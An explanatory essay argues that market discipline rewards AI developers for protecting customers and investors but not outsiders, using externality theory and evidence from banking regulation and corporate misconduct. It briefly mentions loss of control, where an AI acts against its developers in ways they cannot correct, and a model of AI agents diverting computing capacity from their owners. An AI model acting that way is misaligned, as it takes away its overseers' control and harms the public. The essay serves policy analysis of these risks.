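# Why market discipline protects counterparties but not third parties from AI harms

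## What is market discipline, and who counts as a third party?

Companies that develop AI systems have a much stronger commercial reason to prevent harm to their customers, lenders, investors and insurers than to people who have no dealings with them. A business that loses confidential files through a chatbot can cancel its subscription and warn others off. If criminals use the same chatbot to attack a hospital that has never bought anything from the developer, the hospital has no subscription to cancel. If this is right, markets will help make AI safer but leave some of the largest dangers unaddressed. These include misuse, in which a person deliberately uses an AI system to cause harm, and loss of control, in which an AI system acts against the intentions of its developer and users in ways they cannot stop or correct.

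Economists call this commercial pressure market discipline, and the standard definitions come from banking. The International Association of Deposit Insurers, in *Market Discipline*, describes depositors, creditors and investors judging how risky a bank is and restraining it by threatening to withdraw their money. Flannery and Bliss (2019), in *Market Discipline in Regulation*, divide the process into monitoring the bank and influencing it, and hold that both are necessary. A lender has to notice recklessness and also be able to act on it. The same idea applies to any firm, because those who deal with it charge more, demand safer terms or leave when they see more risk.

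A counterparty is anyone who has a contract or trades with the firm, such as a customer, lender, shareholder, supplier or insurer. A third party, or outsider, is anyone the firm can harm who has no dealings with it. An externality is harm to third parties from the firm's activity that the firm does not pay for. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence by an international group of experts, gives the example of AI systems that help people make non-consensual intimate images. The user who makes the image may be a satisfied customer, but the person in it suffers psychological and social harm that is not included in the tool's price.

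### When a risk has a price

A priced risk is one that changes what the firm pays or earns before any harm occurs, so that reducing it brings the firm money. Three conditions have to hold:

1. Someone who deals with the firm bears the loss.
2. That person can see the risk in advance.
3. That person can leave, or charge for the risk.

Crockett (2001) gave a similar list for finance in *Market discipline and financial stability*, when he was general manager of the Bank for International Settlements, an institution that serves central banks. Market participants need enough information, the ability to process it, the right incentives and some mechanism for acting on what they learn. The incentive comes from bearing the loss. Bank creditors watched banks, to the extent that they did, because their own money was at stake. Crockett warned that markets tend to produce too little information, because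 whoever produces it bears the cost while everyone shares the benefit.

Buyers of AI also have this problem. A company choosing between two models can try both on its own documents and count the wrong answers, but it cannot easily find out how either would behave in untested circumstances. Developers know what safety problems came up during development and how their models did in internal tests, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that much of this remains undisclosed. So a model's price can fail to reflect even a risk to its own customers until one of them suffers the loss.

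Many victims of a large AI accident would also be the developer's customers, but a counterparty can't escape every harm by leaving. A depositor who withdraws her money from a shaky bank avoids the loss if it fails. A subscriber who cancels her account with an AI developer avoids its wrong answers and leaks, but she still loses power if someone uses the developer's model to bring down the grid. She could offer the developer a little more money for a safer model, but that would hardly change the odds of such an attack.

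Investors can be in the same position. Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, models an economy in which AI agents divert computing capacity from the work their owners want, and in which more diversion overall makes a loss common to everybody more likely. Each investor allows for their own exposure to that loss but takes its probability as given. Under the conditions of the one-sector model, investors then build too much AI capacity. The direction of the error is not robust, since Pinter also constructs a two-sector case in which they build too little in one of the sectors. In both cases investors ignore what their choices do to the common risk. (Pinter uses "market discipline" for something else, the way in which prices restrain the AI agents themselves.)

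### How much of the harm comes back

The returned share is the fraction of the total harm that comes back to the firm as lost business, costlier funding, damages or fines. Write C for the cost of a safety measure, H for the total harm that an accident would do, p₀ and p₁ for the chance of the accident without the measure and with it, and r for the returned share. A firm that cares only about profit pays for the measure if

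C < r × (p₀ − p₁) × H

The firm spends on a measure only if the cost, C, is less than the expected harm avoided, (p₀ − p₁) × H, multiplied by r, the share of that harm that returns to the firm. Society benefits on net whenever C is less than (p₀ − p₁) × H. The two tests agree for every measure only if r equals 1.

Suppose that spending $50 million a year on safety cuts the yearly chance of an accident from 2% to 1%. The accident would cost the firm's customers $200 million and outsiders $10 billion. The spending therefore prevents an expected $102 million in losses a year (1% of $10.2 billion), about twice what it costs. A firm that bears only its customers' losses would save an expected $2 million a year (1% of $200 million), so it would not spend the money. It would do so only if it bore at least 49% or so of the total losses, the share at which its expected savings reach $50 million.

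| Losses that return to the firm | Returned share | Firm's expected gain per year | Does it spend $50 million? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers' losses only | 2% | $2 million | No |
| Customers' losses and a quarter of outsiders' | 26% | $27 million | No |
| Customers' losses and half of outsiders' | 51% | $52 million | Yes |
| All losses | 100% | $102 million | Yes |

Better-informed or more demanding customers would make little difference. Even if their losses doubled and the firm bore all of them, the gain from the measure would rise only to $4 million. The firm can justify the spending only if it expects the accident to cost it $5 billion, and many firms do not have that much to lose.

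Outsiders do get some protection without paying for it. If the same cut in risk cost $1 million, the firm would pay for it to benefit its customers, and outsiders would gain $100 million a year even though the firm hadn't considered them. But if the cut cost between $2 million and $102 million, the firm would turn it down even though the total benefit would exceed the cost.

The returned share also differs between risks within the same firm. It may be high for a safeguard that stops a chatbot from leaking customers' files and close to zero for one that stops a stranger from using the chatbot to plan an attack on a water utility. A developer can therefore have an excellent record on the first kind of risk and a poor one on the second while acting on the same motives. Real estimates are much less precise than the numbers in the example, because nobody can measure the chance of a rare AI accident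 to the nearest percentage point. A firm that underestimates the danger will spend too little even if all the harm returns to it.

Even when AI harms paying customers, the provider may not bear the full loss. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models one AI provider that sells access to several competing firms, such as travel agencies. In the paper's example, an agency's chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, which damages the agency's reputation. The provider could have trained the model to avoid such mistakes, but it recovers only part of the value of that training through the access fees it negotiates with the agencies. It may therefore invest less than would be best for the industry or for the market as a whole. Competition, by contrast, generally leads the agencies to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profit.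 Tsoy's model covers lower-impact errors and excludes catastrophic risks, so the provider's shortfall arises even where every loss in the model falls on someone in the supply chain.

### Taxing the harm, or bargaining over it

The economist Arthur Pigou gave the problem its classic form in *The Economics of Welfare*, where he described a person A who sells a service to B and in doing so harms others, who cannot make A compensate them. One of his examples is a landholder who preserves game and whose rabbits overrun the neighbour's land. The neighbour bears the damage, Pigou noted, unless the two are landlord and tenant, in which case an adjustment to the rent makes up for it. The rabbits do the same damage either way, but a victim with a contract can charge for it. A and B therefore cannot cure the harm to outsiders by rewriting their own contract, but the state can tax harmful activities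 and subsidise useful ones. In the AI example, a tax equal to the expected harm to outsiders would be $200 million a year at a 2% risk and $100 million at a 1% risk. The firm would then spend $50 million on safety to save $100 million in tax, provided the tax office could tell the two levels of risk apart.

Coase (1960), in *The Problem of Social Cost*, objected that economists reached for such remedies too quickly, and asked what the two sides would do if bargaining cost nothing. Suppose a rancher's third steer will destroy $3 worth of a neighbouring farmer's crops. If the rancher is liable for the damage, keeping the steer costs him $3. If he is not liable, the farmer will offer him up to $3 to get rid of it, so he gives up that $3 by keeping it. In both cases he keeps the steer only if it is worth more to him than the damage and his other costs together. The herd is therefore the same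 size under either legal rule, though the rule determines who pays whom.

Coase knew that bargaining has costs, since the parties have to find each other, negotiate, draw up a contract and check that the other side keeps to it. The outsiders in the AI example are in the farmer's position. Together they would gain $100 million a year from a measure that costs $50 million, so they could benefit by paying the developer to adopt it. But if there are 100 million of them, each gains a dollar a year, which is too little to justify reading the contract. Each would also do better by letting the others pay, because a safer system protects people whether or not they paid. They do not know which of them an accident would hit, they cannot check that the developer did the work, and next month another developer may create the same danger and ask for the same money. Coase thought that regulation might well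 do better where many people are involved, as with factory smoke. He added that officials are fallible and face political pressure, and that doing nothing will often cost the least.

AI may itself make bargaining cheaper. In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Krier, who leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but writes in a personal capacity, imagines that everyone has a personal AI agent that negotiates with millions of others in an instant. Ten thousand residents could then quote a factory a joint price for its emissions. *The Coasean Singularity?*, a chapter on markets with AI agents, also predicts lower costs of searching, communicating and contracting, though with new frictions such as congestion and obscured prices. Such agents could deal with the dollar-a-head problem. They would help less with ignorance, because an agent cannot sensibly price a risk that the developer itself cannot estimate.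 Krier also concedes that the scheme does not cover catastrophic risks, since stopping someone who intends to release a pathogen is a job for the state and not a matter for bargaining.

### An early statement for AI

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, applied this economics to AI developers in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). They started from the usual argument for leaving product safety to the market, which is that customers who can tell how safe a product is will pay less for a dangerous one or refuse to buy it, so the maker invests in safety. They illustrated the limits of this argument with a 2018 recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagens over a possible brake fault. A brake failure can injure the people in the car, one of whom probably bought it, but it can also injure a pedestrian who did not. Their AI examples included the tools that courts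 use to assess defendants before trial, where bias is more likely to harm the defendants than the buyers of the software.

Askell and colleagues qualified the argument in two footnotes relevant to the returned share, r. If a company's ability to pay caps its losses, it may give too little weight to the very worst outcomes. A failure that harms a large part of the population is not wholly external, because it also harms the company or its customers, though the company may still give it too little weight. So r is above zero for a catastrophe but may be well below 1.

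Much of the paper concerns competition, which affects the other side of the inequality. If the first company to release a given kind of system wins the most, a developer that spends months testing loses its place in the race as well as paying the testers' wages, so C goes up. When one company tests less, its rivals then have a reason to do the same. The three writers presented this as a pessimistic scenario, not a prediction. They granted that being first might bring little advantage, and they assumed that companies care only about profit, though they said they did not find this plausible.

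Legal scholars and AI experts have since taken up the argument about outsiders. In *Algorithmic Black Swans*, Kolt (2023) thought market forces were unlikely to deal with rare, society-wide harms from AI because the organisations building the systems do not bear the costs. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts' judgements, includes an anonymous comment that extends the point to loss of control. The expert wrote that developers stand to earn trillions of dollars from AI that could automate the whole economy, and that nobody would hold them liable if such a system led to human extinction.

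## How did markets discipline banks, and whom did that protect?

Bank regulators have gone further than other regulators in trying to use market discipline. Much of that effort went into the Basel accords, international standards for how much loss a bank must be able to absorb. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision writes them. The central bank governors of the Group of Ten countries set up the committee at the end of 1974, after the failure of the German bank Herstatt disrupted currency markets. The committee cannot make law, so its standards bind a bank only once the bank's country writes them into its own rules.

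The first accord, in 1988, dealt with capital, which is mainly shareholders' money and takes losses before depositors do. According to the Bank for International Settlements' *History of the Basel Committee*, the Latin American debt crisis had added to the committee's concern that the main international banks' capital was shrinking while their risks grew. The accord called for capital of at least 8% of a bank's risk-weighted assets, a measure in which safer assets count for less, by the end of 1992. A bank needed $8 million of capital for $100 million of ordinary company loans, $4 million for the same amount of home mortgages, and none for the same amount of US government bonds.

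Basel II followed in 2004 with three "pillars". The first refined the minimum capital rules, and the second had supervisors review each bank's own assessment of its capital. The third required banks to publish information about their risks and capital so that investors could judge which banks were reckless and put pressure on them.

### Why countries adopted a standard that nobody could enforce

Almost every country with active international banks eventually introduced the 1988 framework. One explanation is market pressure. Once lenders knew the 8% minimum capital ratio, a bank that fell below it looked weaker than its rivals and could expect to pay more for funds abroad. Governments that wanted their banks to compete therefore had a reason to adopt the standard, even though no treaty required it.

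Scholars dispute how much of the spread this explains, and some attribute most of it to powerful governments. The United States and Britain agreed on a common capital standard in early 1987, and banks from other countries then faced the prospect of having to meet it to do business in New York and London. Commercial rivalry also played a part, since American banks complained that Japanese competitors could undercut them by holding less capital. The Bank for International Settlements lists the removal of "a source of competitive inequality" among the accord's aims. The two explanations are hard to separate, because investors who prefer well-capitalised banks and regulators who can keep weak ones out of New York both give banks a reason to hold more capital.

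It is also debatable how much safer the adopters became. Japanese banks could count 45% of the unrealised gains on their shareholdings as capital, and much of that capital disappeared when the Tokyo stock market fell after 1989. But to the extent that markets spread the standard, they did so because lenders already cared about being repaid, and the ratio helped them judge how likely that was.

### From a published figure to a safer bank

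The third pillar relies on creditors charging riskier banks more to borrow. Suppose a bank moves into risky property lending. It discloses the new loans, and its creditors read the accounts and conclude that it is more likely to fail. When it next borrows, they ask for a higher interest rate. If it has to replace $10 billion of bonds at a rate one percentage point higher, it pays an extra $100 million a year. Its managers then cut back the lending or raise more capital. Ideally, they foresee the higher cost and never make the loans.

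The Federal Reserve staff study *Using Subordinated Debt as an Instrument of Market Discipline* (1999) called this direct discipline. It also described indirect discipline, in which others watch the price of the bank's debt and act on it. A trading partner may refuse a long contract with a bank whose bonds have fallen in price, and a supervisor may send in examiners.

The study looked at proposals to make large banks issue subordinated debt regularly. If a bank fails, holders of this debt are repaid only after depositors and other creditors, so they have a strong reason to watch the bank. Unlike shareholders, they gain nothing extra if a gamble pays off. Their interests are therefore close to a supervisor's, at least while the bank is healthy. Near insolvency, they may favour a gamble because only a successful one would repay them.

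Creditors who demand a higher rate because of a bank's property loans are monitoring the bank. If its managers respond, the creditors have also influenced it. The evidence for monitoring is much stronger than the evidence for influence.

### Did creditors notice risk?

In the mid-1980s, American bondholders seemed to barely distinguish between safe and risky banks. They had some reason to expect the government to protect them. When Continental Illinois, a large Chicago bank, nearly collapsed in 1984, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures American deposits, put $1 billion into the bank's parent company, which also protected the parent's bondholders. The Comptroller of the Currency, a federal bank regulator, then identified 11 banks as too big to fail. But by the end of the decade, the FDIC had begun to rescue banks without rescuing all their creditors.

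Flannery and Sorescu (1996), in *Evidence of Bank Market Discipline in Subordinated Debenture Yields*, used this change in policy to test whether investors had been inattentive or had felt safe. They studied 422 bonds from 83 banking organisations between 1983 and 1991, comparing each bond's spread, the extra yield over a US government bond of the same maturity, with measures of the issuer's risk. Spreads tracked risk more closely as the guarantees weakened. Banks that regulators or the press had listed as too big to fail also paid less than their risk would suggest in 1985–87, and again in 1991. Investors could evidently tell riskier banks from safer ones when they stood to lose money. Flannery and Sorescu cautioned that this did not establish that markets could control banks.

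A later study, *Market Discipline in Banking Reconsidered* (Covitz, Hancock and Kwast, 2004), found that spreads on newly issued bonds were somewhat sensitive to banks' risk even in 1985–87. That sensitivity rose in 1988–92, as expected, but declined somewhat in 1993–2002, after a new law had required supervisors to step in early at failing banks. Covitz and colleagues suggest that bondholders became less sensitive to risk because they expected early intervention to limit their losses.

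Depositors can also discipline banks. Martinez Peria and Schmukler (2001), in *Do Depositors Punish Banks for Bad Behavior?*, followed banks in Argentina, Chile and Mexico through the 1980s and 1990s and found that riskier banks lost deposits and had to pay depositors more to stay. Deposit insurance did not appear to weaken the effect. An earlier version, *Do depositors punish banks for "bad" behavior?*, reported that even small insured depositors withdrew from risky banks. They may have doubted that the insurance fund could pay, or expected to wait months for their money. Comparisons across larger groups of countries have found that generous insurance does weaken discipline, so the result may not carry over to places where depositors trust the guarantee.

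### Did banks change their behaviour?

Bliss and Flannery (2001), in *Market Discipline in the Governance of U.S. Bank Holding Companies*, directly tested the second half of the process. Using stock and bond returns for 107 American bank holding companies (the parent companies of banks) from 1986 to 1997, they asked whether managers acted after the price of their company's securities fell, for example by borrowing less or changing the dividend, and whether investors valued such actions.

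Bliss and Flannery found no clear evidence that investors had a useful influence on managers. Managers' actions followed price changes in many cases, but seldom in a way that investors seemed to reward. In a looser test, which counted only the direction of the effects, bondholders appeared to have significant good influence in eight cases and significant bad influence in seven. They concluded that supervisors would be unwise to rely on investors to restrain banks.

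The economist Raghuram Rajan, commenting on the paper, pointed out that the test could miss discipline that worked very well. Managers who know how investors will react may avoid foolish risks, leaving no bad news for prices to reflect and no correction to observe. Prices might also fall most when investors are sure that managers will do nothing, so the test would find little response to the largest falls.

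Covitz and colleagues avoided part of this problem by studying a decision that managers clearly make, whether to issue bonds at all. From 1988 onwards, riskier banks were less likely to issue subordinated debt, which suggests that the price deterred them. This effect was absent in 1985–87, when investors still expected rescues. A bank that avoids the bond market can use other funding, including brokered deposits, so the result shows pressure on one financing decision but does not show whether the bank made safer loans.

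### How a rescue changes the price

An implicit guarantee is creditors' belief that the state will rescue them, which weakens their reason to watch the borrower. Its effect on prices follows from what a lender expects to lose:

expected loss = p × (1 − g) × L

Here p is the chance that the bank fails, g is the chance that the state then rescues its creditors, and L is what they lose without a rescue. Suppose a lender would lose $40 of a $100 loan if the bank failed and the state did not step in. When the bank's chance of failure rises from 1% to 2%, the expected loss rises by 40 cents for a lender who expects no rescue, but by only 10 cents for one who puts the chance of a rescue at 75%. The added risk of failure is the same in both cases, but the expected rescue removes three-quarters of the lender's reason to charge for it.

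Acharya, Anginer and Warburton (2022), in *The End of Market Discipline?*, looked for this effect in American corporate bonds traded from 1990 to 2020. Their data covered about 400 financial firms and 1,800 other firms. They classed the top tenth of financial firms by assets as large. They measured risk mainly by how far a firm's assets exceeded its debts, relative to how much the value of those assets fluctuated.

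Between 1990 and 2011, a 10% rise in risk raised the spread by 4.6% for financial firms on average, but by only 0.85% for the largest. A spread of 2 percentage points would rise to about 2.09 at the average firm and 2.02 at one of the largest. Other advantages of size, such as more diverse businesses, probably don't explain the difference, because large companies outside finance showed no similar insensitivity to risk. Changes in spreads during 2008 also fit a government guarantee for large financial firms. Spreads fell more at these firms than at small ones when the US government helped to rescue the investment bank Bear Stearns, and rose more when it let Lehman Brothers fail that September.

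In testimony to the US Senate in 2014, Anginer estimated that this borrowing advantage averaged about 0.3 percentage points a year over 1990–2012, or some $30 billion a year, with a peak above $150 billion in 2009. So investors lent to the largest firms on terms that reflected the taxpayer's financial strength as well as the firms' own, and didn't fully penalize them for taking risks.

For 2012–20, Acharya and colleagues found no significant difference between large and small financial firms, which they read as a recovery of market discipline after the Dodd-Frank Act, the American financial reform of 2010. They also report rival findings, including one by Afonso, Blank and Santos, who compared the bonds of bank parent companies with those of their subsidiaries and concluded that investors still doubted the new rules for imposing losses. Spreads are also ambiguous, because a low one may mean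 that a bank is safe or that investors expect a rescue. Falasconi (2025), in *Bailout Expectations, Default Risk and the Dynamics of Bank Credit Spreads*, tries to separate the two by tracking how spreads move with the probability of default. The comparison by Acharya and colleagues also ends before the bank failures of 2023, which gave creditors new evidence about what governments would do.

### Who bore the losses in 2008 and 2023

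If creditors discipline a bank because they could lose money, it matters how often they do. In 2008, losses varied from one creditor to the next. Lehman's bondholders lost heavily, but the US government rescued the insurer AIG the same week, and AIG's trading partners got their money. Congress then raised the limit on insured deposits from $100,000 to $250,000 per depositor at each bank. The Treasury put capital into banks, and the FDIC guaranteed much of their new debt. Acharya and colleagues compared guaranteed and unguaranteed bonds from the same 16 companies and found spreads about 90% lower on the guaranteed ones. Investors valued an explicit guarantee far more than the expectation of a rescue, even at firms they thought the state would probably save.

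Silicon Valley Bank, a Californian lender to technology companies, is a better test of whether depositors monitor their bank, since more than 90% of its deposits were above the insurance limit. It had bought long-term bonds that lost value when interest rates rose. By the end of 2022, its published accounts showed unrealised losses of about $15 billion on bonds it intended to hold to maturity, nearly as much as its entire equity. Depositors had good reason to read those accounts, but few acted on them until March 2023, when the bank announced that it had sold other bonds at a loss and needed new capital. They withdrew $42 billion in one day. Regulators closed the bank the next morning, and two days later the government said it would protect every depositor in full.

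Depositors disciplined Silicon Valley Bank too late to make it safer, and those who had failed to act earlier lost nothing. The bank's shareholders and bondholders were not protected. The law required the FDIC to recover the cost of covering the uninsured deposits through a levy on banks, so other banks that had no part in Silicon Valley Bank's decisions paid much of it.

Some creditors of Credit Suisse, one of Switzerland's two largest banks, did lose money. The bank had issued about 16 billion francs of bonds designed to absorb losses in a crisis. Investors had demanded high interest for that risk, including 9.75% a year on one 2022 issue. When the Swiss authorities arranged the bank's sale to its rival UBS in March 2023, they wrote these bonds down to zero. Shareholders, who would normally lose everything first, received about 3 billion francs. The bondholders sued, and in October 2025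 a Swiss court held that the write-down had lacked a legal basis. The regulator said it would appeal.

The Credit Suisse bondholders had monitored the risk and charged for it, whereas Silicon Valley Bank's depositors had mostly left their money in place. Only the depositors got all their money back. A creditor might conclude from these cases that watching a bank matters less than belonging to a group the government will protect from losses. The high yield on Credit Suisse's bonds compensated investors for the chance of a collapse and gave the managers a reason to reduce it, but it did not save the bank. Years of scandals and losses had already driven customers away.

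### The damage no creditor priced

Even with no guarantees (g = 0), a lender charges only for p × L, the chance of failure times the lender's own loss. L does not include losses to the shop that cannot renew its overdraft, the staff it lays off, or the sound bank nearby that loses its deposits in the panic. When Continental Illinois was close to failing, the share prices of companies that borrowed from it fell, then partly recovered after the rescue. Those companies were the bank's customers, but their employees and suppliers had no contract with it through which to charge for the risk.

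Imagine a failure that would cost a bank's creditors $20 billion and everyone else $480 billion. At a 1% yearly chance of failure, perfectly informed creditors with no hope of rescue would charge the bank an extra $200 million a year, while the expected cost to society would be $5 billion. Only 4% of the harm would come back to the bank through its borrowing costs. If the creditors thought a rescue 75% likely, the figure would fall to 1%. Ending implicit guarantees would quadruple the pressure in this example and still leave 96% of the harm out of the price. (Shareholders would lose money as well, but only up to the value of their shares.)

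Systemic risk, the danger that one failure will spread through the financial system, is an externality in the same sense as factory smoke. The split between counterparties and outsiders therefore already exists in banking, an industry with published accounts, specialist analysts and daily prices.

Market discipline can even add to outsiders' losses. A depositor who withdraws her money brings the bank's failure closer for everyone slower to withdraw. The Federal Reserve study describes a similar danger with subordinated debt. Its holders cannot demand early repayment, but a sharp fall in the debt's price might frighten depositors, who can, and the run might spread to well-managed banks.

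Regulators responded with two kinds of rule that serve different purposes. Basel III, which the Basel Committee agreed in 2010 and later extended, includes a capital surcharge for banks whose failure would do the most damage. The surcharge is based on a score that reflects a bank's size, complexity and links with other banks, which bear more on the harm to outsiders than on the loss to any one creditor. When the Federal Reserve set its own surcharge, it reasoned that if one bank's failure would do five times as much damage as another's, it should be about a fifth as likely, and holding more capital makes failure less likely. Creditors would not have asked for this adjustment, because a lender with $1 million at stake can lose no more than $1 million at either bank.

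Rules on loss-absorbing debt deal mainly with the implicit guarantee. They require the largest banks to issue enough long-term debt that the authorities can cancel or turn into shares if the bank fails, so that creditors pay before taxpayers do. In the US, the FDIC would take over the parent company and impose losses on its shareholders and creditors while the bank's branches and payment services kept running. That would help outsiders too, because much of the harm comes from interruptions to those services. Some evidence suggests that investors take the threat of losses seriously. Acharya and colleagues cite a study of 37 European banks by Lindstrom and Osborne, in which bonds open to such losses paid higher spreads than comparable bonds and responded more to risk.

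The rules work only if the authorities are willing to use them. Apart from the bonds written off in 2023, Credit Suisse had tens of billions of francs of other debt that the Swiss regulator could have converted into shares under its prepared plan. The government instead arranged a sale to UBS and backed it with public guarantees, because it feared the plan would set off an international financial crisis.

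## Do markets punish firms for harming people who do not trade with them?

Research on corporate misconduct covers pollution, money laundering and the mis-selling of financial products as well as bank failures. When a regulator exposes misconduct, the fall in the company's share price shows roughly how much investors expect it to lose. On average, companies lose far more than their fines when the victims are customers or investors, but little beyond what the law makes them pay when the victims are outsiders.

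### Why a seller keeps its promises

Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, asked why a firm would deliver the quality it had promised if no court could force it to. Their answer was repeat business. Suppose buyers cannot judge a product until they have used it, but they tell each other when a firm cheats, and then they all stop buying from it. The firm can make a quick profit by selling shoddy goods at the full price, but it gives up its profit on every later sale. It keeps its promise if

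present value of future profits from honest sales > one-off gain from cheating

If the interest rate is 5%, a firm that earns $10 million a year indefinitely from loyal customers has an income worth $200 million today. It will therefore deliver good quality unless it can gain more than $200 million by cheating. But if competition has driven the price down to the cost of production, the firm may have no future profit to lose, in which case it will cheat. Klein and Leffler concluded that buyers may have to pay more than the competitive price to be sure of good quality. Money that a firm has sunk into its brand can also reassure buyers, because the firm cannot recover it once customers leave.

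Klein and Leffler assumed that managers place no value on honesty for its own sake, so only the threat of lost sales keeps them honest. That threat protects buyers, but the model includes only buyers and sellers. Harm to anyone else changes neither what a firm gains by cheating its buyers nor what it loses in future sales. A paint factory that poisons a river can keep its customers as long as the paint is good.

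Customers might still leave a firm that harms outsiders if the harm changes how they expect the firm to treat them. Alexander and Arlen argue in *Does Conviction Matter?*, a study of how American prosecutors settle corporate crimes, that reputational damage depends on the views of the people who deal with a firm, not those of the wider public. But a crime against outsiders can lead those people to suspect that the firm's managers are dishonest or its internal controls are weak. An AI developer that let criminals steal its model, for example, might also be careless with customers' files. Theory alone cannot settle how strong this indirect effect is.

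### Measuring a lost reputation

Most of the evidence comes from event studies, which estimate how far a piece of news moved a share price. Prices move every day for other reasons, so researchers first work out how the share usually moves with the market. They then subtract the return they would have expected from the one that occurred:

abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)

Here α is the share's usual return on a day when the market is flat, and β measures how strongly the share follows the market. If α is zero and β is 1.2, the share should fall 1.2% on a day when the market falls 1%. If it falls 4.2%, the abnormal return is −3%. Researchers usually add up abnormal returns over several days, in case the news leaked early or investors took time to absorb it.

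The reputational loss is what remains of the fall after subtracting the money the firm has to pay:

reputational loss = abnormal fall in market value − fines − compensation

For a company worth £10 billion, an abnormal return of −3% is a loss of £300 million. If it has to pay a £20 million fine and £30 million in compensation, the reputational loss is £250 million. Investors presumably expect the company to lose that money through fewer sales, costlier loans or worse terms from suppliers. But the £250 million also includes anything the researchers failed to subtract, such as the cost of future lawsuits or the loss of profits the company was making from the misconduct.

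### Forty British cases

In the United States, news of misconduct tends to come out in stages, from press rumours and an official investigation to charges, a settlement and shareholder lawsuits. In the early stages, investors have to guess how large the penalties will be. A large fall in the share price may therefore reflect fear of a large fine as much as a damaged reputation.

Armour, Mayer and Polo (2017), in *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets*, largely avoided this problem by studying Britain from 2001 to 2011. The Financial Services Authority, then Britain's financial regulator, and the London Stock Exchange normally kept an investigation secret until it was over. They then disclosed the offence, the fine and any compensation in a single announcement. Shareholder lawsuits were almost unknown in Britain, so investors had little further legal cost to estimate.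 The regulators later began to announce investigations before completing them, which made later cases less suited to this kind of study.

Armour and colleagues started with 341 enforcement cases, of which 83 involved listed companies or their subsidiaries. They dropped 43 of these, mostly because the news had leaked, the amount of compensation was still unknown, or other news about the company came out at the same time. In 26 of the remaining 40 cases, the company had harmed its customers or investors, for example by selling unsuitable mortgage products or by giving shareholders important news late. In the other 14, it had harmed outsiders, for example by neglecting checks against money laundering or by trading to move the price of another company's shares.

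| Average, as a share of the company's market value | Customers or investors harmed (26 cases) | Outsiders harmed (14 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Abnormal return over three days | −2.62% | +0.24% |
| Fine | 0.13% | 0.19% |
| Compensation | 0.18% | 0% |
| Reputational loss | 2.31% | None (a gain of 0.43%) |

The 2.62% fall was statistically significant, but the 0.24% rise was not. The difference between the groups was also significant, and fines cannot explain it, because the average fine was higher in the cases with outside victims. Across all 40 cases, Armour and colleagues put reputational losses at nearly nine times the fines. Reputational losses were about five times fines and compensation combined, averaging 1.41% of market value compared with 0.27%.

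Some of the apparent reputational loss could have been profit that companies lost by stopping the misconduct. Armour and colleagues tested this by comparing offences that had clearly raised profits, such as mis-selling, with offences that had not, such as failing to protect customers' confidential information. Reputational losses did not differ significantly between the two. Companies with larger fines did not suffer larger reputational losses either, which suggests that investors did not treat the fine as a measure of how badly customers would react.

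### How much can 14 cases show?

With so few cases, the estimate for harm to outsiders is imprecise. Based on the test statistic Armour and colleagues report, the true average effect could plausibly be anything from a fall of about 2% to a rise of about 2.5%. A fall of 2% would be close to what companies lost for harming customers, so these cases alone cannot show that investors ignore harm to outsiders.

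The difference between the groups is better supported. It remained significant after Armour and colleagues allowed for company size, industry, payment size and the 2007 financial crisis, although it shrank from 2.8 to 1.5 percentage points. They also put most of the excluded cases back in, which raised the number with outside victims to 23. The average abnormal return in those cases was still close to zero, at 0.12%. One possible reason for the slight rise is investors' relief that the regulator had not found an offence against customers.

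The penalties for harming outsiders were also small. HSBC and UBS each paid £100,000 in 2005 for failing to report transactions properly, an amount that investors in banks that large could reasonably ignore. By contrast, Abbey Life, part of Lloyds, paid a £1 million fine and £140 million in compensation for mis-selling mortgage products. The sample includes nothing like an industrial disaster, so it is not evidence of how customers would treat a company that had killed thousands of strangers.

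Very large harms to outsiders can move share prices. BP lost about half its market value within two months of the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010. But the company also faced clean-up costs, fines and claims that eventually exceeded $60 billion, so the fall is poor evidence that customers or suppliers punished it.

A three-day window also misses slower consequences, such as skilled staff leaving or legislators tightening the rules years later, unless investors foresee them. Armour and colleagues followed prices for ten days after the announcements and found no recovery in the cases that harmed customers or investors, but ten days is still short. Over a year or more, so many other things affect a company's share price that it is very hard to tell how much of a change the misconduct caused.

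### Fraud and pollution in the United States

American researchers have studied more cases and more serious offences, though the announcements they relied on came in a messier sequence. *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (Karpoff, Lee and Martin, 2008) covers all 585 companies that federal authorities pursued for misstating their accounts between 1978 and 2002. These companies lost an average of 38% of their market value as the news came out.

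Some of that loss was a correction, because false accounts had inflated the share price. Karpoff and colleagues attributed 24.5% of the loss to this correction, 8.8% to legal penalties and the remaining two-thirds to lost reputation. A company worth $1 billion would lose about $93 million from the correction, $33 million from legal penalties and $253 million from lost reputation. The victims of such fraud include shareholders and lenders, who can refuse to supply more money or demand better terms. The reputational loss also tended to be larger at companies that relied more on unwritten understandings with the people they dealt with, as Klein and Leffler's theory would predict.

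In pollution cases, by contrast, Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005) found in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* that share prices fell significantly when companies broke environmental law, but by amounts similar to the legal penalties. Companies with larger penalties also lost more value. The researchers concluded that polluters are disciplined largely by the law and little by reputation.

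Mirova's *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, an asset manager's summary of that research, covers 478 violations from 1980 to 2000. Share prices fell by an average of 1.69% at the first report of an allegation. Where the penalties were known, fines and damages averaged $13.2 million, and cleanup or compliance costs averaged $93.6 million. About a fifth of the loss in value appeared to be reputational, but this was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The size of the fall did not depend on the type of environmental harm. The cases came from a single newspaper and so were probably more newsworthy than most, which should have made reputational damage easier to find. In more recent cases, prices have fallen by less, and the average reputational loss is still not statistically significant.

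All these estimates of lost business come from share prices. Alexander (1999), in *On the Nature of the Reputational Penalty for Corporate Crime*, looked for more direct signs in cases where public companies faced allegations of federal crimes. She found that reports of customers ending or suspending dealings with a company, and of managers or employees leaving, were more common when the victims were customers than when they were outsiders. This supports the explanation that share prices fall because counterparties change how they deal with the company.

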